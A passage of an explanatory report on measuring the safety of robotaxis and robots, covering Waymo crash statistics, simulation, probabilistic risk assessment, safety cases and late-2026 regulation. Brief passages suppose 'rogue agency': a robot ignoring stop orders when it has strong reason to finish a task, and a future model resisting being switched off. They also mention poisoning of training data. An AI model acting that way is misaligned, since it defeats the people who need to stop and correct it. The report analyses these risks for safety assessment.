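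Safety comparisons also depend on what is counted. The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. That correction raises the required mileage to about 300 million miles. Waymo describes a larger mismatch, between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Robotaxi companies count crashes per car, so the second rate is the fair comparison. The US has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first number as the benchmark makes a robotaxi fleet look about 70 percent more dangerous than it is.

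### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Injuries are now common enough to compare. Waymo publishes the newest figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

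| Study | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

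According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo calls its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the data on serious injuries, but the factor is less than 6 for all injuries and about 3 for crashes serious enough to report to police. The serious-injury figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from 85 to 99 percent.

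The hardest part of comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its estimated 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged that 78 percent, across all companies, were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported.

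The choice of human benchmark matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. If we compare Waymo's own injury rate with the lower benchmark, the reduction in San Francisco falls from 90 to 47 percent. This comparison understates the reduction, because Waymo counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues leave out.

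Another criticism is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a fairly serious crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag deployments have fallen as much as injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole improvement.

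The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions, then checked the classifications against the coded data on where the vehicles touched. The coded data indicated that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only 7 of these the same way. The coded data are still favourable to the robotaxis, which were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle in fairly serious rear-end crashes.

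The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, because methods with different weaknesses agree. For example, a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The size of the benefit is less certain, and the figures leave out freeways and snow. They also don't cover other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Crash rates also leave out the harm from blocked streets, such as when a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

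### Incident records for robots and drones

The records for other machines are much less complete. In the US, drone pilots who fly under the commercial rules must report an accident that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, including those involving robots. Larry Layne, a government researcher, found 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces between 1992 and 2017, mostly involving conventional industrial robots. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. But none of these records includes the number of hours the machines worked, so nobody can tell whether robots became more dangerous or just more common.

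The AI Incident Database covers many kinds of machines and software and consists mostly of news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the database's self-driving incidents by the miles that autonomous cars drove in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The study includes the caveat that the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California. Journalists are also far more likely to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine than a warehouse robot that breaks somebody's finger.

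### Why mileage suits some dangers better than others

Mileage is good evidence about common blindspots and about instability in a single car, because a fleet of thousands will soon run into both. For instability across a fleet, the relevant count is the number of blackouts and network failures rather than miles. A company can drive hundreds of millions of miles and experience only one or two citywide blackouts.

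The $3/N$ formula assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, and an attacker breaks that assumption. A fleet's record therefore contains no information about an attack that nobody has tried.

A robot's record of obeying stop orders may likewise fail to predict rogue agency. The robot may obey every stop order until it meets a task it has unusually strong reason to finish, or until its maker installs a more capable model. That record would not cover the new situation or the new model.

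Every software update raises the same doubt on a smaller scale, because the figures above pool all of Waymo's releases. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day on a new release, and the company replaces it after six weeks. The cars cover 25 million miles. If there are no deaths, the company can conclude only that the death rate is below 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. Injuries are more informative, since over the same distance one would expect about 95 injury crashes at the human rate and 17 at Waymo's. A company can therefore discover within weeks that a release injures far more people, but for deaths it has to assume that the new software resembles the old. That assumption calls for caution, given the update that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

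### Simulation and the reality gap

Simulation can test a release before it reaches the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests provide evidence about deaths without waiting for the software to drive a billion miles. But they cover only crashes that human drivers had, and a robotaxi can cause new kinds. For example, human drivers' records would not have suggested testing whether a car pulls over with a pedestrian underneath.

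To estimate risk from simulated failures, engineers also need to know how often each event happens. If a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in 1 in 1,000 simulations, the risk is one collision per 100 million miles. If the simulator overestimates the grip of wet tyres and the true figure is 1 in 200, the risk is five times higher.

Perlo and colleagues describe this "reality gap" as a persistent difficulty for robots that learn in simulation. Engineers can measure part of it by staging the same event on a test track and in the simulator. However, close agreement on staged events is only limited evidence that the simulator is accurate for events too dangerous to stage, which is where engineers most need it.

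### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents that have never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step and combine these probabilities. The estimates for individual steps often come from the failure records of parts such as pumps and valves.

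*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method works less well for AI. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, its behaviour changes with each retraining, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper therefore replaces exact probabilities with broad bands, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Assessors go through the system's abilities and the things it can affect, trace how each could lead to harm, choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their reasons. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

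Consider a fleet of delivery robots that meets a million pedestrians a year:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| There is thick fog | 1 in 100 |
| The robot's software misses the pedestrian in the fog | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| The bumper switch fails to stop the robot in time | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| All three happen | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The fleet would injure between one person every ten years and ten people a year. This range is wide but still useful, because a few thousand cheap tests of the bumper switch could narrow it considerably. The multiplication assumes that the steps are otherwise unrelated, so if freezing fog also jams the switch, the true risk is higher.

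The method is designed for general-purpose AI and its effects on society, but the same approach could apply to a robot's language model. It is weakest for attackers and rogue agency. Assessors can use weather records to estimate how often there will be fog, but they have no similar records for estimating how often someone will try to poison a robot's training data, or how often next year's model will resist being switched off. Two careful assessors might choose bands a thousandfold apart. A single total on a report card would hide their disagreement, but if they wrote down their reasons, others could at least see what to dispute.

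### Safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the $3/N$ rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion demands without a failure. Engineers therefore also need arguments based on how the system works. A document that sets out these arguments and their evidence is called a *safety case*, or assurance case. For an AI system, a central decision is how much the case should rely on the AI's training and testing, and how much on the simpler systems that guard it.

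Two standards guide this work. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. Koopman helped write it. It lists many topics that a safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. Companies that follow it also track indicators that would show when a claim in the safety case has proved false. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to matters such as whether the training data cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.

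A branch of a safety case for a robotaxi might start from the claim that the car always waits for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. With invented evidence, it could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the bus and its signals | 2,000 recorded encounters without a miss | The recordings come from two cities, neither with snow |
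| The car waits until the signals stop | 50,000 simulations, including every past incident | Simulated bus drivers may behave too predictably |
| Nothing can overrule the decision to wait | A code review, and trials in which remote staff give a wrong answer | A later update may add another way to overrule it |
| The company will learn of any failure | A comparison with cameras on the buses' stop arms | Many buses have no such camera |

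The evidence in the first row is weaker than it seems, because a system with no misses in 2,000 encounters could still have a true miss rate of 0.15 percent. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses every school day, that rate would mean an average of three misses every four school days. The company could collect more recordings, or keep its cars away from schools at pick-up times until it has them. A single video of a car passing a stopped bus would disprove the claim, so such videos are an obvious indicator for it.

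A safety case can end up justifying a decision that a company has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown successfully for over 30 years, so they overlooked serious fire hazards. Robotaxi companies with excellent crash statistics could make the same mistake. The best protection is an independent reviewer who has access to the evidence and a reason to look for gaps.

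A safety case can cover all four sources of risk, but each needs a different kind of claim. A claim about blindspots can give a failure rate per mile. A claim about attacks has to specify the attacker's access and budget, for example "nobody with $10,000 of equipment and no inside knowledge can hide a pedestrian from the system". For rogue agency, the safest claim is about something outside the model, such as that the power switch works whatever the model does.

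### The rules in late 2026

Governments ask for very different kinds of evidence that a driverless car is safe. The US doesn't require federal approval before one goes on the road, although states such as California issue permits. Federal regulators mostly act afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The agency can also press for a recall if it finds a defect, as it has with Waymo.

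Teoh and colleagues describe weaknesses in the reporting. Companies can redact a crash description completely, and they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting property damage, which brings it closer to police practice. Fewer minor crashes will therefore appear in the data, even if the cars have not improved.

The EU relies more on duties that apply before sale. Its new Machinery Regulation, which covers robots but not road vehicles, applies from 20 January 2027. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to addressing rogue agency, because it prohibits machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. It also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to make them dangerous.

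The EU's AI Act adds requirements for human oversight, accuracy and protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples in high-risk systems. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements would apply to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Perlo and colleagues warn that the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules creates confusing requirements for robot makers.

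UN vehicle regulations, which don't apply in the US, also cover automated driving. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a much broader draft on automated driving and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in use.

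| Rule | Rogue agency | Instability | Blindspots | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports | Only if it causes a crash | After a crash, but not most fleet stoppages | After a crash | Only if one causes a crash |
| US recalls | Once someone finds a defect | Once someone finds a defect | Once someone finds a defect | Once someone finds a defect |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Limits on task and movement | Reliable control systems | Detection of people near mobile machines | Foreseeable malicious attempts |
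| EU AI Act | Human oversight | Robustness to errors | Accuracy and data quality | Poisoned data and adversarial examples |
| UN draft on automated driving | Indirectly, through the safety case | Safety case and monitoring | Safety case and monitoring | Mostly left to the UN's separate cybersecurity rule |

An entry in this table means only that a rule addresses that source of risk. None of these rules sets a maximum rate at which a machine may ignore an order to stop, and engineers have no agreed way to measure that rate. The US has no equivalent of the EU's machinery rules for household robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a robot proves dangerous, but by then the robot is already in people's homes.
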